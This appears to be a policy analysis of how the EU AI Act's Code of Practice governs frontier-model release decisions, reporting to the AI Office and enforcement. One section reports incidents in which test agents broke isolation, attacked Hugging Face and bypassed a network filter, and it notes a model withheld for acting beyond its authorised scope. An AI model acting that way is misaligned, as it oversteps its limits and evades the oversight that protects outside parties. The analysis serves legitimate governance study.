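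Someone who wants to misuse AI will choose the least protected model, so a careful developer that holds back may lose customers and influence without making anyone safer. However, each release changes the baseline for the next one. In an invented example, a company tolerates at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables a major attack on infrastructure. Its new model would create a 3% chance on its own, but a rival's model already creates a 3% chance. Because many of the same attackers could use either model, the new release would raise the total only to 3.4%. The company stays within its limit only if it counts the 0.4 points its model adds instead of the full 3%. If five more developers reason the same way and each add 0.4 points, the total reaches 5.4%, although each of the six stayed within its limit.

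The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a marginal-risk clause. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than a competitor's. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet the law, contains no such clause. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so newer rival models cannot make its model appear less dangerous.

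The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which discusses how to apply the Code. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, the Office said that a company could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards. He advises companies to read that qualification carefully because it narrows the clause considerably. Two reports by the digital-policy project CADE agree on the Office's position but describe the clauses differently. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* refers to companies that advance their models' capabilities in response to unsafe competitors, while *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to companies that change their safety approach.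 Either kind of clause can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

None of the three accounts defines "exceptional" or lists the evidence a company would need. The AI Office gave its position in a meeting, and that position does not bind a court. But the Office enforces the rules, so a signatory that ignores its position takes a legal risk.

### Anthropic's competitor condition

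In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 of its policy is instead built around public risk reports and a roadmap for safety work.

This condition conflicts with Measure 4.2 if Anthropic uses it to decide on a release in the EU, because that measure ties the decision to the risks of the model itself. The size of a company's lead over its rivals does not affect how likely its model is to cause harm. A company that finds the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway because a rival is close behind breaks its commitment under the Code.

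Anthropic could argue that the condition is part of the definition of "acceptable", because the Code measures some risks against what people can already do, and a rival's model is arguably among the things they can already use. Two other parts of the Code weaken this argument. The shortcut for similar models works only with a reference model whose risks its developer has accepted after a full assessment, with an exception for older models, so an unsafe rival does not qualify. The security rules also include a comparison with competitors. As METR notes in its template, a company need not apply the security measures to a model that is weaker than one whose parameters anyone can download, since there is little point in guarding such a model against theft. The drafters left this comparison out of Measure 4.2, so it is difficult to argue that they meant it to apply there.

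The AI Office's position allows a narrow exception, but a leading developer usually has close competitors, so the exception would apply most of the time if lacking a significant lead were enough to qualify. Anthropic can comply with both its own policy and the Code if it applies the competitor condition only to its voluntary pledge and judges EU releases by a stricter Framework.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

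On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", its highest tier, for cyber capabilities. Following its rule on safety margins, it did not wait for proof before pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

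The criterion came from the Preparedness Framework, which defines the Critical cyber level in the same words as Tier 3 in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI therefore had to justify going ahead by pointing to its safeguards. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days.

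This is compatible with Measure 4.2 if the safeguards work well enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The test shows how much OpenAI relies on the filters, but it did not measure the risk of the public version, which has them.

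Astra also affects OpenAI's Framework, whose cyber scale ends at Tier 3. Once OpenAI accepted that Astra had reached the level that Tier 3 describes, it needed a higher tier, because the Code requires at least one that its models have not reached.

The public documents do not identify who made the decision in this case. Under the 2025 rules, it would have been the chief executive or his delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The same executives would then have owned the risk and made the final decision, leaving the board to check them.

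### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to make the model public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, OpenAI met Measure 4.2's requirement for risks a company finds unacceptable by keeping the model off the market.

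OpenAI restricted the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its capabilities, limiting who could use the most dangerous ones. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave, even when the user had no bad intentions. Checking users' identities can help against hackers, but not when a model exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control refer to a model's potential for unauthorised action, though the company calls most of them exploratory.

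The report does not make clear how far the model was from acceptable or which test result decided the matter. It also does not name the tier or the person who made the decision. Companies normally have to publish their reasoning only when they release a model, so the public tends to learn less about a decision not to release one.

### The release of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The Responsible Scaling Policy set the criteria, and under its 2025 version the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have decided. The company's finding and the release conditions are harder to establish than for Astra, but a document from June shows how the company applies its thresholds.

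In the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can help a capable group considerably without enabling it to create a novel weapon. If Anthropic had defined CB-2 as significant help to well-resourced groups, the same evidence would have put Mythos 5 above the threshold.

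The launch of Opus 5.5 also shows how hard the competitor condition is to apply. In late September the model led the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with 58 points, while GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. Whether five points is a "significant lead" is a matter of opinion, and the index measures general ability, so a lead on it may not reflect a model's lead in a dangerous field such as biology. Google announced its next frontier model eight days after the launch. A pledge to pause that depends on a lead could therefore apply one week and lapse the next, even if the model had not changed.

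Anthropic also restricted a release, giving only selected and vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, other developers may soon need to adopt this approach under the AI Act, since staged access, vetted users and restrictions on publishing a model's parameters all match the guidance on reducing systemic risk. But Anthropic attributed the restriction to the danger of misuse and defenders' need for time to prepare, so it may well have done the same without the Code.

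### Incidents during testing and training

In the summer of 2026, several models still being tested reached systems outside their test environments. In the most serious case, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, took part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

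Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, with the earliest cases in April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that government testers at AISI had similar problems in late July, when agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and contained the incident within about an hour.

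These cases are better evidence of how well the companies judged their test environments than of how well they judged their models. A release decision rests on the assumption that a model can do little harm before release because only the developer can use it, and that assumption depends on the tests being isolated. The Code makes isolation more important because it requires testers to get the most out of a model and give it suitable tools, so the most informative test of hacking ability is also the most dangerous to run carelessly. The difference between AISI's hour and Anthropic's months also suggests that monitoring outgoing traffic matters as much as isolating the test.

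A more favourable reading is that the tests worked. They showed, before the general release of later models, that capable agents may exceed their instructions, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar problem. But the tests also harmed outsiders, and in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed the attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents.

The incidents also show a weakness in the Code's timetable, because the harm occurred during development, when a company may still rely on lighter tests. If its Framework has no criterion for running a dangerous test, the company has little reason to invoke Measure 4.2 at that stage. OpenAI's public summary comes closest to such a criterion, since it partly covers internal models that circumvent oversight.

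OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked both companies, among other things, how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

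OpenAI's first round of changes did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large training run restarted, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had added sufficient safeguards, so it again set its own standard for deciding whether to proceed with development.

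In September Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could observe training and testing as they happen, which the Code does not require. The Code's independent external evaluators test the model for the full assessment, and by then it may already have spent months in environments like those from which the agents escaped.

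## What does the AI Office receive, and when?

The AI Office tracks a release mainly through the company's Framework and its Model Report for that model. The company must give the Office both documents unredacted, except where a national security law requires it to redact parts of a Model Report. The Office must handle the contents under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

A company normally writes one Model Report per model. It may cover several models together if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others, and it may refer to documents it has already sent instead of repeating them.

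### What the Model Report contains

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, its training method and data, what it can do and tends to do, and how it differs from the company's earlier models. The company lists the versions it releases or uses and how they differ in risk and safeguards. It must also explain what people use the model for, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models, so the Office can learn how far the company relies on AI to build its next model.

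The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). If the model later does something harmful, the Office can check whether the company intended that behaviour.

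The company provides most of the evidence under Measure 7.3. It explains how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how probable and severe it thinks the harm is. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with people's.

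For each relevant test, the company must add at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. The samples let the Office see why a model failed. If a software bug stopped it halfway through a task, for example, the score understates its ability. But if a bug spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time, and the Office would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Office may ask for more samples, and the company must then provide "a sufficiently large number".

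Under Measure 7.3, the company also describes the safeguards, their known limitations, and the security measures. It outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how its future models may differ, and what new safeguards it will add. The Code allows for these plans to change.

Measure 7.4 concerns reports by outsiders, described later in this section. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could affect risk management more widely, such as a more efficient architecture, a new way of improving capabilities, or a model whose written reasoning has become hard for people to follow. The Office needs this information to judge whether existing tests and safeguards will still work on the next generation of models, though a company might regard it as a trade secret.

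### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" for why the model's risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. If the hypothetical developer in the earlier example released its model with the narrow margin, it would have to state its allowances of five points for weak elicitation and three for later improvements, and explain why they are large enough. It might do this by showing how much its earlier models gained after testing. The Office could compare the explanation with those of other signatories, which outsiders usually cannot do.

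The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the example, one condition could be that a tester gets the current model to solve more than 43% of the hacking tasks, five points above the developer's own result. Others could be that users connect the model to much better hacking tools, or that criminals get around the safeguards of a similar model.

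If one of these conditions occurs, the company normally has to update its Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment. A company therefore commits itself to more when it writes "above 43% on this test" than when it writes "a material increase in capabilities". This gives it some incentive to choose the vaguer wording, and Measure 7.2 does not require the conditions to be measurable. But other events, such as a serious incident, also require an update, so the company cannot avoid the duty altogether by leaving a condition out.

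Finally, the company describes how it decided to proceed. It must say whether input from external actors informed the decision, and whether and how input from independent external evaluators did. If OpenAI followed this measure for GPT-6 Astra, the AI Office has an account of how the company made that decision, but the public documents do not identify who made it.

The Office does not get a Model Report when a company decides against a release, because one is due only for a model that the company places on the market. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did not require one. The Office may still learn about a withheld model from the notification under Article 52, from an incident report or from the plans in another model's report. But the Model Reports it receives cover only models whose risk the company found acceptable, so the Office has less material for judging where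 companies set the limit on acceptable risk.

### The calendar of one release

A signatory must first notify the Commission within the two-week limit in Article 52. Under Measure 1.1, it must confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to show the Framework to the AI Office under Measure 1.4. The Model Report is due "by the time" the signatory places the model on the market, so it may send the report on the day of release.

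Suppose a company without a Framework learns on 5 January 2027 that further training will take its model past the compute threshold. It releases the model on 2 March and takes the full time allowed under every deadline, including a permitted delay for the Model Report.

| Date in 2027 | Last day for | What the AI Office then has |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Notifying the Commission | Notice that the model exists or is on its way |
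| 16 February | Confirming the Framework | Nothing new |
| 23 February | Showing the Framework to the Office | The company's criteria, one week before release |
| 2 March (release) | Sending an interim Model Report | The reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk |
| 23 March | Sending the full Model Report | The test results and other evidence, three weeks after release |
| 23 September | Sending the first regular update, counting from the full report | A new assessment |

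The company in this example learned late that its model would meet the condition. A company that plans a training run of many months usually knows its computing budget much earlier, so it has to notify the Commission and confirm a first Framework well before release. Companies that already have a Framework only need to send updates. If such a company confirmed an update on 1 March, the day before release, the Office might not see the new text until 8 March.

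Measure 7.7 permits the delay of up to 15 business days "to facilitate the placing on the market". A company that uses the delay must send an interim report "without delay", with the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. In the example, the Office can read on 2 March that the company considers the risk acceptable and why, but it may have to wait until 23 March for the full test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports. By then customers will have used the model for three weeks, and if the company has published the parameters, anyone may have copied them.

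The company must complete the full assessment before release, so the delay does not give it more time for testing. Commitment 7 also refers to creating the Model Report before release, so on a strict reading the company may postpone only submitting the report, though in practice an unfinished report is the obvious reason to ask for more time.

A company may use the delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Measure 7.7 does not define good faith, specify how a company should request the delay, or set a deadline for the Office to answer. If the Office refuses, the company must send the full report by the day of release, but the refusal does not directly affect when it can release the model.

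The timetable has no approval step and no waiting period for the AI Office's review, because the two-week period before release starts when the company confirms its own Framework, whether or not the Office has seen it. The Code also sets no deadline for the Office to reply to a Framework or a Model Report. A company that hears nothing may release its model, but it cannot treat silence as consent, and the Office can object at any time after the release.

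### After the release

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Besides the conditions the company listed itself, Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and better test methods that cast doubt on the original results. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

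The rule is stricter when the company itself changes the model, because it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. But the Office may receive the updated report afterwards. If the company in the example confirms its updated report on 31 May and gives customers a more capable version the next day, it has until 7 June to send the report. The good-faith delay also applies to updates and could extend this to 28 June. When a company improves a model in steps, the Office's information can therefore be several weeks out of date.

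Companies must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They need not do so if the model is similarly safe to a reference model on every identified risk (as described earlier), if its capabilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. The company in the example could skip its September update if it planned to release a successor on 10 October. Measure 7.6 does not specify what happens if that release is delayed.

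Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The company must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as to health or property. The time starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty. If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a serious breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July 2026, five days after it linked the attack to its own agents. A company may thus have to tell the Office about a model within days of an incident, even if it has not released the model and owes no Model Report.

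The Office can also ask for material that companies keep on file, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, the full account of the tests, and records of the key decisions in the risk assessment. Companies must keep the main technical documentation for at least ten years after release. The Office makes formal requests for information under its powers in the Act, which the next section covers.

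### Evidence from outside the company

Most of what the Office receives comes from the company that wants to release the model. The main exception is the work of independent external evaluators, who must test the model alongside the company's own staff under Appendix 3.5. The company selects them and explains its choice in the Model Report. They need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and secure ways to handle information. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access.

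The company must give external evaluators adequate access, time, information and computing power, and may not store or analyse their tests without their express permission. It must also give the AI Office a description of the access and resources the evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information themselves, which lets them report if they had too little time.

The company then includes any available evaluators' reports in the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators still control whether their findings are published, and including a report does not mean that the company endorses it. But Measure 7.4, which covers these reports, is not part of the interim report. If a company uses the good-faith delay, the Office first learns from the company how the evaluators influenced the decision, and may not see the evaluators' reports until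 weeks later.

A company that uses one of the two exemptions from external testing must show in the Model Report that it met the conditions. One exemption is for companies that searched and found no qualified tester, so it depends heavily on what counts as "qualified". Very strict requirements would leave few eligible organisations and let more companies say that they found no one, while loose requirements would let a company satisfy the rule with a weak test.

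Independence is also a matter of degree. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, but it does not state at what point payment creates dependence. A testing firm that earns 2% of its income from one developer risks less by publishing a result the developer dislikes than a firm that earns half its income there.

The AI Office has begun to work out more exact requirements for external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 where the Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part, asking for clarifications of the scoring system and commenting on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office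 published its written response on 21 October and warned that its views may change as the field develops. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 between those two dates, so neither had this published guidance when choosing its evaluators.

Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. These findings can reach the public and the Office without appearing in a Model Report, and can give the company grounds to update its report.

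### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company initially judges whether publication is necessary, and the measure sets no deadline. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

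A public summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It does not have to include the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would fail, or how the company reached its decision. Outsiders could learn that the invented developer found its cyber risk acceptable without learning that a margin six points wider would have stopped the release. The company also does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model.

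Companies have sound reasons to keep some details confidential, such as a list of the tasks on which a safeguard fails, which would help an attacker. But an attacker would learn little from a margin of eight points, so a company would find it harder to justify withholding the margin than the test material on security grounds.

### How the reporting rules changed during drafting

The drafters explained many of their changes in notes to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission presented that draft on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), four months before the final version. The final chapter has no such notes, so the reasons for the last round of changes are less clear.

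| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early information about a model | Assessment of the specific model within four weeks of notifying the AI Office | Company-wide Framework, but no assessment of the specific model |
| Deadline for the Model Report | By the time of release | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Updates | After material changes | After material changes, and every six months for the most capable models |
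| External input into decisions | Framework states if and when it plays a role | Model Report also describes whether it did in the particular case |
| Samples of test inputs and outputs | No rule in the measures on the Model Report | At least five for each relevant test |
| Models for internal use only | Company considers notifying the Office of significant use | No equivalent |

Compared with the third draft, the AI Office lost the most information in the early stages. Under that draft, it would have received a forecast of the model's capabilities, the available test results, the planned safeguards and an analysis of the risks during development. The company would have had to update this assessment at certain milestones if significant risks arose before release, for instance because the model could undermine its safeguards or escape from the company's systems. In the invented calendar, the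 Office would have had information about the model itself by mid-February. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing and training, the period these updates would have covered.

Providers had complained that the assessments in the previous draft would create too much paperwork for too little gain. In response, the drafters dropped a separate assessment of whether providers followed their Frameworks, and wrote that they expected to streamline the rest further. Under the final chapter, a provider reviews its Framework at least once a year and records any breaches. Measure 1.4 requires it to send the Office only the Framework and its updates, so the Office does not automatically see the record of breaches.

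In March 2025, the drafters wrote that some stakeholders had understood the second draft to require a new Model Report at least every six months. They replaced fixed intervals with updates after material changes, partly to avoid unnecessary work. The final text combines these updates with a six-month interval, which makes it harder for a company to leave its report unchanged by arguing that nothing important has happened. The delay of 15 business days also appeared only in the final version.

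The third draft did not propose that the Office approve releases. A note in the draft stated that the rule on external input "does not require input (or authorisation) from external actors", only openness about whether a company uses such input. The final chapter keeps this principle, but Measure 7.2 extends the openness from the general policy to each release.

The Office's role in testing shrank as well. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had a separate commitment on outside assessors, which the drafters later acknowledged had named the AI Office as a possible evaluator. When stakeholders objected, the drafters replied that they had not meant the Office would necessarily assess models before release. The third draft still let companies choose assessors the Office had recognised, and gave them until November 2025 to find one because many stakeholders thought there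 were too few mature organisations. The final chapter has neither the recognition route nor the separate grace period. It also narrows the outside assessors' task from risk assessments to model evaluations, so they test the model but need not judge whether the company's overall conclusion is sound.

The drafters also narrowed the public reporting requirement. The second draft required companies to publish redacted Frameworks and Model Reports, a practice the drafters described as common in the industry. In March 2025, they limited this to cases where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate risk, to align the rule with the AI Act. At that stage, a published summary still had to include the reasons for releasing the model. The final chapter does not require companies to publish those reasons, so only the AI Office can count on receiving them.

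## What happens when the AI Office disagrees?

The AI Office may receive a company's full evidence only after the model is on sale, so a disagreement will usually concern a model that people already use. The Code has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The Office has to rely on the Commission's powers under the AI Act, which it can use because the Act defines the Office as part of the Commission, in a definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, left these powers over models unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedural details and took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

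Under Article 89, the Office may monitor whether companies adhere to approved codes. But Article 101 allows fines in only four situations: a company infringed the Act, mishandled a request for information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model. Breaking the voluntary Code is not one of them. To fine a company over a release decision, the Commission has to base its objection on the Act, and how easily it can do so depends on the kind of disagreement.

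### Three kinds of disagreement

**The company broke its own Framework.** Suppose the invented developer's Framework calls for an allowance of at least eight points for weak elicitation, but the company added only five. The Office has to show what the Framework required and what the company did, and it can find both in documents the company sent. It would rely on Measure 4.2, which lets the company proceed only after applying its criteria, and on Commitment 1, which requires signatories to implement their Framework as well as write it.

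The Office could then argue that a company that skipped its own method did not properly assess the risk, as Article 55(1)(b) requires. It could also cite Article 55(2), which requires a provider that does not "adhere" to an approved code to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. If adhering means following a code and not merely signing it, the company can no longer use the Code as proof of compliance. The company might reply that its Framework was stricter than the law, so even the smaller allowance was enough to comply. The Office therefore has more to enforce against a company with precise, demanding rules than against one with vague rules.

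Suppose the company followed its Framework exactly, but the Office thinks the criteria are too lax because the cyber tier begins at 80% instead of 50%. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies a correct figure, so the Office would rely on Measure 4.1, which requires the company to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. It could also cite Commitment 1, which calls for a "state-of-the-art" Framework in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

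The Office's best evidence would be a comparison with other signatories. If all of their cyber tiers begin at a much lower level of ability, the company has to explain why its own does not. The company's risk estimate could also count against it, for example if it put the chance of a major attack at 5% a year for a model just below the tier. Even so, the Office's position is weakest here. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the legislators left key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private companies, which makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a company decided wrongly.

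**The evidence does not support the finding.** Here the tier is reasonable, but the tests were poor, perhaps because the testers gave the model too few tools or too little time. The Office can rely directly on Article 55(1)(a), under which providers must evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It has to show that a competent tester would have obtained a different result, which it can do by repeating the test, without having to argue about how much risk society should accept.

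A dispute about a safety margin can fall into any of these categories. If the Framework fixed a larger margin than the company used, the company broke its Framework. If the Framework fixed a very small margin, the company's criteria may be too lax. If the Framework left the margin to be decided for each model, the dispute is over whether the evidence supports the company's choice.

### Is a wrong judgement a breach of the Act?

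Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Whether a company breaks the law by wrongly judging a risk acceptable depends on how one interprets those words.

On a strict reading, the company has failed in its duty to mitigate if a serious risk remains, however careful it was. The wording gives this reading some support, because the legislators qualified the neighbouring duties, requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and state-of-the-art tests, but did not qualify the duty to mitigate.

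On the milder reading, the company must do what a competent and careful provider would do. Three points favour this reading. First, no company can eliminate every risk, and the legislators did not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Second, the Commission may fine companies only for intentional or negligent conduct. Third, under Article 93, described below, the Commission can request safeguards because of a serious risk without first showing that the company broke a rule. It would have little need for that power if every serious remaining risk were already a breach.

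The milder reading is more convincing, at least where a fine is at stake. On that reading, a wrong acceptance judgement breaches Article 55(1)(b) if it resulted from a poor assessment, or if the company left out safeguards that a careful provider would have used. A company that tested well and explained its reasons has probably not broken the law, even if it later turned out to be wrong. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so the EU's courts have had little opportunity to decide the question.

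Companies may also point out that the Code asks only for "appropriate" measures, though the word does not appear in Article 55(1)(b). But signatories recognise in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that chose a less advanced test would therefore have to show that it conclusively ruled out the risk.

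The Code's reference to the state of the art limits a developer's choice of methods much more than its choice of risk level. Researchers can identify the most advanced way to test a model's hacking ability, but no state of the art exists for how many attacks a society should tolerate. The word "appropriate" therefore leaves developers the most room in deciding where a risk tier begins and how large the safety margin should be. The Commission would struggle to justify a fine for such a choice if the Code permits it, since the Commission itself assessed the Code as adequate.

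### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof shifts from the company to the Commission as the consequences become more severe. At first, the company has to explain itself and the Commission needs little more than a reason to ask, but to impose a fine, the Commission has to prove its case.

| Step | What the Commission must show | What the company must do | Can people still use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
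| Informal contact | Nothing | Cooperate as necessary | Yes |
| Information request (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Answer correctly and completely | Yes |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Give access | Yes |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | No breach, because the company volunteers them | Offer safeguards that address the risk | Depends on the commitments |
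| Requested safeguards (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation gave rise to serious and substantiated concern | Add the safeguards or contest the request | Yes, with the safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Comply or contest the request | Only in part, or not at all |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Comply or contest the order | The Commission can prevent it |
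| Fine (Article 101) | A breach, committed intentionally or negligently | Answer the preliminary findings | Yes, unless another measure applies |
| Court review | That its decision was lawful, if the company raises a plausible error | Identify the errors | The court can suspend a measure |

The first three steps do not affect availability, so a company can sell a model throughout an investigation unless its own criteria require it to stop.

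### From report to evaluation

The hypothetical developer releases its model on 2 March 2027 after adding the narrow margin to its score of 38%, which keeps it below the 50% tier. When the full Model Report arrives on 23 March, the Office's staff notice two problems: the testers gave the model fewer tools than customers can connect to it, and the company's last three models each gained six points in the months after testing. With the wide margin of 14 points, the model would have reached the tier. The Office doubts that the evidence supports the developer's finding.

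On 6 April the Office calls the company. The Office needs no formal grounds to call, and the company has no deadline to reply, although Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary. The company answers that its testers were skilled and that its models now improve more slowly after release, but the Office is not persuaded.

Some disputes begin outside the Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, and the Office informs the AI Board before using its powers. A company that builds products on a model can also complain about the model's provider. Mondaq notes that such a complaint does not establish liability, but that a well-supported one can give the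 Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

On 20 April the Commission sends a formal information request, which it can do without suspecting a breach. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask for the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sets the deadline, in this case 18 May. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and in this case it gets another week. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

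The company sends its complete test records, which show what its testers did but not what better-equipped testers would have achieved. That gap gives the Commission a ground for testing the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the Board, if the information it gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground doesn't require a prior information request, so the Office could have skipped the request if it had been more worried.

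On 15 June the Commission adopts a decision requesting access by 29 June. The decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, and it may set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not disrupt the tests. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the model's parameters, its source code and the servers it runs on. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the company cannot study them and train its next model to pass them.

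The Commission may appoint outside experts, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This may cause a shortage of eligible experts, because the Code requires signatories to hire external evaluators from the same small profession. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but a company could use it to object. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, so most objections will probably fail.

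The procedural rules set no deadline for finishing an evaluation. In the example, the experts report on 10 August that the model solved 47% of the tasks once they gave it tools that customers already use.

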